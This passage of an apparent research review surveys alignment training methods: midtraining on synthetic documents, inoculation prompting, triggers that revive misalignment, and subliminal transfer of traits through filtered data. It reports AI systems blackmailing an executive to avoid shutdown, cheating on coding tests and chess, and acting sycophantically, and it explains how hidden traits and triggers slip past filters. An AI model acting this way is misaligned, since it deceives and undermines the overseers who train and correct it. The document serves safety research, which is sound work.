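Choosing between two described actions is very different from acting. Geodesic accepts this and says the test measures propensities, since its models were too weak for long tasks with tools. To check the questions, the team gave them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. So the questions do separate good answers from bad ones, but only by having obvious answers. A model that can give the right answer may not act on it when the situation is less clear.

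The synthetic documents were also close to the test, because the researchers generated them from the main questions. The textbook questions partly address this problem because they share no documents with the training data, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on overlapping topics.

A comparison with fiction suggests that similarity to the test matters a lot. Geodesic tried two collections of stories about admirable AIs during midtraining, including versions of public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion added. Both did much worse than the documents based on the questions. The team says similarity to the test may be the main reason, though another possible reason is that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery.

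Filtering may also leave a model ignorant of misconduct, so that it generalizes worse once it encounters some. Suppose later training accidentally rewards a model for cheating on programming tests. A model that has read about reward hacking can treat this as a familiar flaw in the training setup, while one that hasn't may draw a broader and worse conclusion about what kind of character it is supposed to be.

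Geodesic replies that its results favor adding good examples rather than removing all mention of bad ones. The good documents often show an AI considering the misaligned option and rejecting it, so the model learns about both. *Alignment Pretraining* compares this to training on bad answers with prompts that explicitly request bad behavior. It suggests filtering only especially harmful material, such as details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

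The experiments provide only a little evidence on the concern itself. Before post-training, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on tests for traits such as psychopathy. Its answers were closer to chance, which Geodesic interprets as a poor grasp of how an AI should behave. However, the filtered model did not do consistently worse than the others after the harmful fine-tuning. Nobody tested what happens when training accidentally rewards cheating.

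*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative essay, argues that the good documents could cause problems too. A capable model might recognize them as fabrications and come to distrust its makers for trying to manipulate its view of the world. One reply in the discussion points out that no experiment supports this and that developers could tell the model what the documents are for. That seems an easy precaution whether or not the worry is justified.

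### OpenAI's test on a larger scale

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used Geodesic's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 good documents (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number of bad ones, and a third skipped this step. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. It left out safety training because that could have masked or amplified the documents' effect.

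On Geodesic's own questions, the good-document model scored best of the three and the bad-document model scored worst, as expected. All three scored much better than Geodesic's models had, with smaller gaps between them than Geodesic found. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

Beyond those questions, the pattern mostly disappeared. OpenAI ran seven tests in a chat format, including tests of deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and of compliance with the company's published rules for its models. The model trained with good documents and the one trained with bad documents scored about the same on five. The model with good documents behaved better on a test of blackmail, and the model with bad documents behaved better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on all seven as the model trained without extra documents.

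In the last group of tests, the models had to do tasks, including programming problems they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI tentatively suggests that reading about misalignment, whether the text shows AI behaving well or badly, makes the subject more salient, which may help a model learn good conduct during reinforcement learning. The models might instead have become better at recognizing tests, which OpenAI did not check. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Geodesic got large effects from a similar amount, but in a smaller model and mostly on questions that resembled the documents. OpenAI ran each condition only once, so some of the differences between individual tests may be noise.

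### Later training that agrees or conflicts

Anthropic got better results with a different kind of text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in invented scenarios. In one, an AI agent learns from company emails that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. The researchers generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

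The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The evidence for this is indirect. Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as though safety training had changed what it expected of the character called Claude but not of other AIs. Using stories to change those expectations also reduced misbehavior. But Anthropic did not pretrain a model without text portraying AI as evil to see whether the blackmail disappeared.

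The results from OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to compare because so much differed, including the documents, the models and the tests. The reinforcement learning that followed also differed, which may matter. Anthropic's rewarded harmless behavior, which its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's had nothing to do with safety.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later training directly. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following the rules of a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They first trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 example assignments in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing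 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

The documents also had only partial success in teaching the model rules that the examples didn't demonstrate. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter documents. Results were worse when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI applying them. In a separate model, replacing the example assignments with reinforcement learning reduced the benefit of the charter documents from 34 percentage points to 8.

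The task was artificial and involved no harmful behavior, and most conditions had one training run. The result still suggests that Geodesic's harmless fine-tuning was a mild test, because nothing in it contradicted the good documents. After training with the 2% of conflicting examples, the model usually chose the cheapest crew but still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would probably have missed the change.

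## Training on bad answers under a prompt that asks for them

In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a few conflicting examples undid most of the earlier training. Developers can't always find and remove such examples, and sometimes every example has the same fault. Inoculation prompting keeps the bad answers but adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The developer drops the instruction when running the finished model.

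Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had the idea independently and published it in October 2025, both under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The instruction resembles the "bad" tag in tagged pretraining, but the training set need not contain any examples with a "good" tag. Good conduct therefore has to come from the model's behavior before fine-tuning, which the method tries to leave unchanged.

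Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a harmless case. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on answers to math problems, all written in all-caps Spanish. When the training prompt was "You always respond in Spanish", the model answered new questions in all-caps English 75% of the time, although it had seen no English answers in fine-tuning. When the training prompt was instead an instruction to use capitals, 96% of answers were in normally written Spanish. Both figures are for a test prompt that included a request for concise answers. Without that request, the 75% fell to 35%.

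### Why asking for the behavior helps

Fine-tuning changes a model most where the model gave the training answers low probability. A malicious answer from a helpful assistant is improbable, so training on it shifts the assistant's default behavior. If the prompt already describes the assistant as malicious, the same answer is more probable, and there is less pressure to change the default.

Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C, let M₀ be the model before fine-tuning, and let T* be the level of the trait in the training answers. If training succeeds, the model reaches T* under the training prompt, so the trait changes there by T* − T(M₀, training prompt). Let k be the fraction of this change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Then

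change under ordinary prompts = k · [T* − T(M₀, training prompt)]

Suppose the answers show a trait at a level of 90 out of 100, and the model normally shows it at 10. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model to 90. If an inoculation prompt already brings the untrained model to 70, only 20 points remain to be learned, and with k = 1 the trained model shows the trait at 30 without the prompt. If the prompt elicits the full 90, the model stays at 10.

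The formula also applies to the wanted trait, so a good inoculation prompt must not elicit that trait. In a small test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, asking for brief answers kept the model from becoming brief while it still learned to be playful. But asking for playful answers also stopped it from learning empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be warm.

A developer can use the formula to choose among prompts before training, by measuring how strongly each one elicits the bad behavior. Across the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried, this measure's correlation with successful inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. The measure was useless in a fifth setting, which used Qwen-2-7B, a base model that follows instructions poorly. None of the prompts made this model cheat on coding tests before training, so the formula predicts that they should not have worked, but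 they did. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the content of the prompt evidently mattered. The model may have learned to follow instructions early in fine-tuning, after which the prompt could begin to account for the cheating.

Tan and colleagues tested the mechanism more cleanly. They taught a model that it speaks German when its name is Alice and Spanish when its name is Bob, then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. A model that had not learned the association beforehand spoke German as Bob too after the same German training. "You are Alice" worked as an inoculation only for the model that had already learned to associate Alice with German.

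### Insecure code, hard-coded tests and sycophancy

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user can also make it praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior beyond the training task emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues reproduced it in GPT-4.1 using a dataset in which every answer contained insecure code. Adding the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt during training made misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions very rare. Surprisingly, the prompt "You are evil" worked much less well.

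*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports results for three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had received alignment pretraining. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three, so the two methods don't seem to interfere with each other.

Although the prompt stopped the misconduct from spreading, Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so they would not have suited a developer who wanted a competent programming model. They scored about the same on general knowledge tests as models trained without inoculation.

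Wichers and colleagues tried to remove the narrow fault itself. They trained Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that all cheated by returning the exact value a visible test expected. The inoculation prompts asked for code that passes that test and fails on other inputs. With two of the four prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. The researchers think the model learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples. When half of the solutions were correct, all four prompts produced this improvement.

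The experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, used a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 problems about greatest common divisors. In every example, the user proposed an answer and the model praised and confirmed it. The user's answer was always correct, so the problem was that the data never showed a user making a mistake. Training with most prompts that asserted the user was correct made the model less sycophantic but slightly less accurate on these problems. Small changes in wording also mattered here. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

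A model can agree with users less often without correcting them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt this test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculation rarely led the model to reject a false answer and supply the right one. This looks like another coverage problem. The training data contain no corrections, so the method depends on whether the original model can correct users and tends to do so.

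### Prompts that bring the behavior back

The formula describes behavior under ordinary prompts, but the model has still learned to behave badly under the training prompt. Repeating that prompt usually brings the bad behavior back, as expected. More worryingly, Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" also brought out broad misconduct in models inoculated on insecure code.

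Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this more widely in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. System prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then produced misaligned answers. The same system prompts had no such effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code.

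Another experiment used a dataset of about 3,000 ordinary answers and 90 that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner. The 90 bad answers made up about 3% of the data, and each is harmless by itself. Their questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When given that instruction and asked for its name, a model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of ten inoculated models answered "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%, so inoculation had made the behavior easier to bring out deliberately.

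Related prompts had erratic effects. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the Hitler answer 0% of the time in some models and 90% in others, although the models differed only in random seed. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" elicited it. A different inoculation prompt, which asked for answers a famous 20th-century person might have given, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts elicited it again. Developers would have trouble predicting which outcome they would get.

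Like inoculation, mixing good data into bad data can leave such triggers. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who ran only the standard test would have seen almost no misalignment.

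Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that the evidence for inoculation is complicated because any fixed training prompt can tie whatever the model learns to that prompt, including the wanted skill. In the formula, k is then low, and both traits appear weaker once the prompt is removed. Varying the prompt's wording across training examples weakened this tie and restored the wanted trait, but it also restored some of the unwanted one. Part of what looks like selective learning may therefore be a general failure to transfer, but not all of it can be, because irrelevant prompts inoculate much less well than relevant ones.

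### When the model writes its own training answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so an inoculation prompt can also make those answers worse. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the method's drawbacks, but cites an Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the company's own reinforcement learning.

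Recontextualization avoids the problem by using two prompts. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misconduct, then trains on them under one that permits it. The answers should therefore contain less misconduct, and the training prompt explains any that remains. According to Tan and colleagues, this can make models exploit flaws in a task's scoring less, while the reverse change, removing a prompt that explains the behavior, makes them exploit such flaws more.

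Alex Mallen, who worked on Wichers and colleagues' paper, points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general inoculation prompts work well in reinforcement learning, whereas fine-tuning and recontextualization seem to need specific ones. That is a serious limitation, because a specific prompt requires the developer to know in advance how the model will cheat. (A general prompt did work in Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning, but there the target was the broad misconduct rather than the insecure code.)

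Training a model on its own answers may also leave fewer prompts that trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, repeating this prompt after training produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning had no effect. Using self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a reliable remedy.

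### Putting back a few clean examples

If every training example comes with the inoculation prompt, none shows the model how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called stratified inoculation, which adds a small clean subset without the prompt. In the paper's data, 95% of the examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as correct technical vocabulary in reckless financial advice. The other 5%, about 250 examples, show only the wanted trait.

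The method repeats each clean example about five times, so that clean examples make up a quarter of the training run. It gives them varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. Some of these prompts are neutral, some state irrelevant facts ("Honey can remain edible for very long periods"), and some ask for the opposite trait or tell the model to reject the inoculation prompt. All the mixed examples keep the inoculation prompt.

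The table shows how strongly models expressed the unwanted trait under a standard assistant prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three columns of results use the same 5% of clean examples.

| Unwanted trait | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Fine-tuning on 100% clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 69 | 47 | 23 | 21 |
| Writing in capitals | 83 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
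| Poetic style | 67 | 16 | 11 | 20 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 82 | 58 | 23 | 27 |
| Harmful financial advice | 90 | 77 | 17 | 5 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 95 | 73 | 23 | 18 |

Ordinary inoculation did little to stop harmful advice in the subject the model was trained on, but it worked better against the spread to other subjects. Averaged over the three kinds of harmful advice, emergent misalignment was 57% after ordinary fine-tuning, 23% with ordinary inoculation and 8% with the stratified version. The 8% figure is less certain because only about a third of the stratified models' answers in the financial case were coherent enough to count.

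Stratified inoculation also reduced leakage, which is the appearance of the unwanted trait under other prompts that don't ask for it. For financial advice, leakage was 79 with ordinary inoculation and 29 with stratified inoculation, compared with 4 for a model trained only on clean data. The wanted trait usually survived better too. In the capitals experiment, for example, the score for answering in French rose from 53 to 71. Technical vocabulary in the financial experiment was the exception, falling from 88 to 80.

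Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative, which is to filter out the mixed examples and train on the 250 clean ones. The next table shows averages over all six traits. For both the wanted trait and leakage, 0 is the level before fine-tuning. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after training on fully clean data. For leakage, 1 is the level after ordinary training on fully mixed data.

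| Training | Wanted trait | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 250 clean examples, once each | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 250 clean examples, about 20 times each | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Filtering followed by repetition therefore suppressed the unwanted trait better than stratified inoculation did, and retained nearly as much of the wanted one. But repeating so few examples damaged some models. In the financial case, 287 of 600 answers were too corrupted to score. The bad examples seem useful mainly because they add variety, which lets the model learn the wanted trait without overtraining on a tiny set.

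Stratified inoculation also relies on an accurate filter. Mixed examples in the clean subset raise leakage substantially, while clean examples left under the inoculation prompt do little harm, so the filter should be strict about which examples it accepts as clean. The researchers knew every label because they constructed the data, but with only 5% of the examples clean, a real filter could easily let through as many mixed examples as clean ones.

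The model can also still show the unwanted trait when prompted for it. In the French experiment, the stratified model still wrote about 91% of its letters as capitals under its inoculation prompt. Replacing half of the training answers under that prompt with clean ones roughly halved the unwanted traits under it. Another extension ties the unwanted traits to a secret password, which a company could remove from users' messages before they reach the model.

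### Replacing the prompt with removable weights

Riché and colleagues replace the training prompt with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be attached to a network and later removed. They first train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and, with it still attached, train a second adapter on data that show both the unwanted trait and a wanted one. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second one less toward producing it. They then discard the first adapter and deploy the network with the second.

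Inoculation also works with an adapter, which gives the model no permission to behave badly. This suggests that making the bad answers less surprising is enough. Permission could still contribute when the method uses a prompt. In that case, the model may learn that the bad behavior was permitted, and so remain obedient when the permission is gone.

An adapter can also inoculate against behaviors that no prompt can elicit. In one experiment, all the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the original model couldn't use. Models trained with inoculation adapters learned to answer in plain French, though the training data contained none, and didn't reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to prevent models from learning the cipher.

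In three experiments where inoculation prompting left surprising triggers, the basic adapter left none that Riché and colleagues could find. An automated auditor also held 20 conversations with each model to search for prompts that elicit harm, and the prompts it found did not make the adapter-trained models more harmful than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, but there is a reason to expect it. Anything the new adapter learned to do only when the frozen adapter was present should disappear when the frozen adapter is removed.

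Across nine experiments, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did, but its main drawback was that it retained less of the wanted one. Two versions that learn when to weaken the frozen adapter retained more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. They also brought back some triggers, though these were weaker than the ones inoculation prompting left. The averages are too uncertain to show how large any advantage is. The method also requires access to the network's weights and a separate dataset showing only the unwanted trait. That dataset need not resemble the main one, and in six experiments unrelated text worked about as well as closely matched text.

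## Filtered examples that still teach the discarded behavior

Inoculation keeps the bad answers and aims to limit what a model learns from them. The more obvious approach is to remove them, though people usually worry that some will slip through. In two experiments from 2025, the trained models acquired the unwanted trait even though apparently no bad answers remained in the data.

### Honest solutions from a model told to cheat

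Alex Turner, who had also described self-fulfilling misalignment, suggested that a model might learn to cheat even from perfectly labeled data. Researchers working with Turner tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by returning the wrong value for that test's input.

The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant cheating in this way, and said it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, it cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem and kept only those that a language model judged honest. They also checked many of the answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 answers with no known cheats.

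Next, they fine-tuned the model on the honest answers without the cheating prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than before training. A control model, trained on honest answers with the cheating prompt left in, cheated less often than before, so the increase came from removing the prompt. Removing the prompt this way is the reverse of recontextualization.

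The researchers report that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that were all cheats. As one reader objected, the comparison is a little misleading because the ordinary training kept the cheating prompt, which would have worked as an inoculation.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program, because the filter checked only the program. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in 50% of the answers that the filter kept, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one case, when asked to find the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed the wrong test, considered a workaround, and then wrote a correct function.

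Several readers argued that filtering on outcomes had kept honest answers that contained suspicious thinking. As a made-up example, suppose the model cheats half the time when it thinks about the tests, and never otherwise. If the prompt makes it think about them in 56% of answers, it cheats in 28%. The filter removes those answers but keeps the other 28%, which contain the same thinking and end honestly. These make up 39% of the remaining data (28 out of 72). Suppose also that, before training, the model thinks about the tests 10% of the time without the prompt, and so cheats 5% of the time. If training on the filtered data raises the first figure to 39%, the model will cheat about 19% of the time without the prompt.

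This assumes that training doesn't change how often such thinking leads to cheating. But every training example ends honestly, which should make cheating less likely. In a model that already cheats a lot, this second effect could be larger, and the results fit this. After training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the prompt, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already had high rates, cheated less. But every model cheated more than after training with the prompt left in.

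One reader suggested that the filter instead selects among problems, dropping those where cheating comes naturally and keeping those where the model only talks about it. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest answer even when the problem tempted the model to cheat. Training on the programs alone, with the reasoning deleted, would be the most direct test of either explanation, but they reported no such run. They saw the effect again in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge, but tried no other kind of task. They think the effect is almost certainly not why current commercial models cheat.

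### Preferences carried by numbers

A stricter filter could have removed the suspicious reasoning in the first experiment, but the data in the second contained nothing comparable. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those lists, leaving out the instruction about owls. According to Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student chose the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

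Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that their filter discarded 23% to 38% of the number lists for breaking the required format, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. None of the remaining lists were bad in content, but the owl-loving teacher wrote all of them, so the bad share was 100% if judged by origin. Code and worked mathematics could also carry traits. Teachers fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

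Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose could do the same if its meaning was fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A language model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words related to dolphins. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

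They then gave the dolphin-loving teacher sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Students trained on its paraphrases still preferred dolphins by 18 points. A second judge found that fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases had softened the insults. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect. A filter for praise of dolphins would have passed all of this text, and a developer trying to counteract the preference might have added it.

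Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that cheating, as well as harmless animal preferences, can pass from one model to another through number lists. They steered a 27-billion-parameter model to cheat at chess against a strong engine, for example by overwriting the board, and had it write 100,000 number lists. Students trained on the lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered toward cheating. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as from the numbers it chose. This is common when companies train one model to imitate another, but the probabilities reveal more about the teacher than published text would.

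### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. A simplified version shows the idea. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

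Δ = η · JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, take the dot product with δ:

δ · Δ = η · |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore moves the student's weights toward the teacher's in general, including whatever part of δ concerns owls. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two J's, and the product can be positive or negative.

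The argument doesn't establish how large the pull is. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, since that teacher's weights are identical to the student's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They propose that the prompt "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar direction itself.

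The teacher's direction is the average difference between its activations with and without the prompt. When a student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction, while those of a student trained on neutral numbers hardly moved that way. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model brought out the preference, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of it. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers kept almost all of the preference from passing to the student.

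The account also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to pick up a preference for those whose direction could steer the model's stated preference. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the numbers had an effect.

It also explains why a filter fails. A direction that makes a model talk about cats also slightly shifts its other outputs, in ways that are unrelated to cats and depend on how that network is wired. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves these shifts. A copy of the same model can reproduce them most easily by adopting the direction, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the same shifts may not correspond to any useful direction.

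A single direction does not fully explain what a student learns from its teacher, however. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's unrelated word lists and answers. The student partly learned the task. On ordinary test inputs, the best single direction they could find explained 39% of the variance, compared with 38% for the student. On inputs that fell between those used in training, it explained only 11%, compared with 29% for the student.

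A shared starting model also helps, but it isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many pairs of small, 160-million-parameter models. The table shows how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical gain in those cases.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
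|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some pairs with nothing in common did much better than the median, and one student gained 61 points. But the strongest transfer between different models often required training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

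Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as in the originals. These random lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the small models, but only 5% to 36% in models with about a billion parameters. In some models, much of the hidden signal is therefore a slight preference for certain numbers. A filter that checks one list at a time could not detect this preference, though someone who knew what an unbiased teacher would have written could.

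### A fragile effect, or a matter of settings

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on training only a small LoRA adapter instead of the whole network, as most of these experiments do. They found that the preference was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student then named wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1% under a prompt that identified it as Qwen.

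The dependence on adapters seems to come from the training settings. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small model while training all its weights. The model that Nief and colleagues used also acquires such preferences, at every adapter size and under full training, when the learning rate is tuned to each adapter size and the training data includes up to a million number lists instead of 10,000. This is less reassuring than the original finding because large developers have plenty of data.

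A trait that appears only under some prompts may be latent under others. Vo and colleagues trained chains of models, each only on number lists from the one before. The first model always mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. Its student did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation of students 21.1% of the time, while the original model never did. They chose two of the three chains partly because most of the teachers' lists passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical. When they removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question, and adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made it mention owls even without that prompt.

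A tester could also miss the trait by asking about the wrong thing. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), students of a teacher that loved emerald could become more inclined to name green than emerald. In 75% of 900 combinations of teacher and setting, another trait, usually a similar one, gained more than the teacher's own. This is also a problem for prevention, because existing preventive methods, including inoculation prompting, require the developer to know which trait is passing from teacher to student (*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026).

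### Tracing a trait to its examples

If reading the examples doesn't reveal the problem, a developer could try to measure what each one does to the model. This is the aim of data attribution. A common estimate of how much a training example z contributes to a behavior q is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(q)

Here ∇L(z) is the change in weights that would make the model worse at predicting z, and ∇L(q) is the equivalent change for q, an answer that shows the behavior. If the two point the same way, training on z also makes that answer more likely. H corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. It is far too large to compute exactly, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

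*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models and several animals. The best, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. For a 3-billion-parameter model and a teacher that loved dogs, training on the highest-scoring 30% of number lists had as much effect as training on the whole dataset. Students trained only on low-scoring lists could end up naming dogs less often than the untrained model. For elephants, the scores separated the lists less well. In a 7-billion-parameter model, scores for whole lists were nearly useless for every animal except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

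Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole lists, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many lists. The most effective approach was to mask the roughly 10% of tokens at which teachers with different favorite animals would have written different numbers. But finding these tokens requires several such teachers, which a developer facing an unknown trait would not have. Attribution has a similar weakness, because it needs examples of the unwanted answer to compute ∇L(q). Weckbecker and colleagues also calculated their scores on a model that already had the trait.

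Attribution gave steadier results on data that was openly bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of career advice, all wrong or unsafe. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. WildGuard, an ordinary classifier of harmful text, was less useful, since removing the fifth it scored as most harmful had no significant effect.

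The ranking was therefore informative, but a drop from 45% to 40% is a poor result for a filter. Training on only 5% of the examples gave a misalignment rate of anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on which ones Paulo and colleagues chose. But even the least influential examples made the model misaligned, and a random 5% was enough to produce about the full rate. To get rid of the misalignment, a developer would have to remove nearly all the bad advice. A content filter can do that. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard told them apart almost perfectly. Attribution would be most valuable for data like the number lists, where a content filter has nothing to detect, but it has been unreliable there.

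### Which corpora are exposed

Text written by a language model can clearly pass on unwanted traits even after filtering, especially when the model trained on it comes from the same base model. This happens when a company trains a model on that model's own filtered answers, or on those of another version with the same base. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of text and testing that model for unwanted traits, which may be easier than finding the traits in the text.

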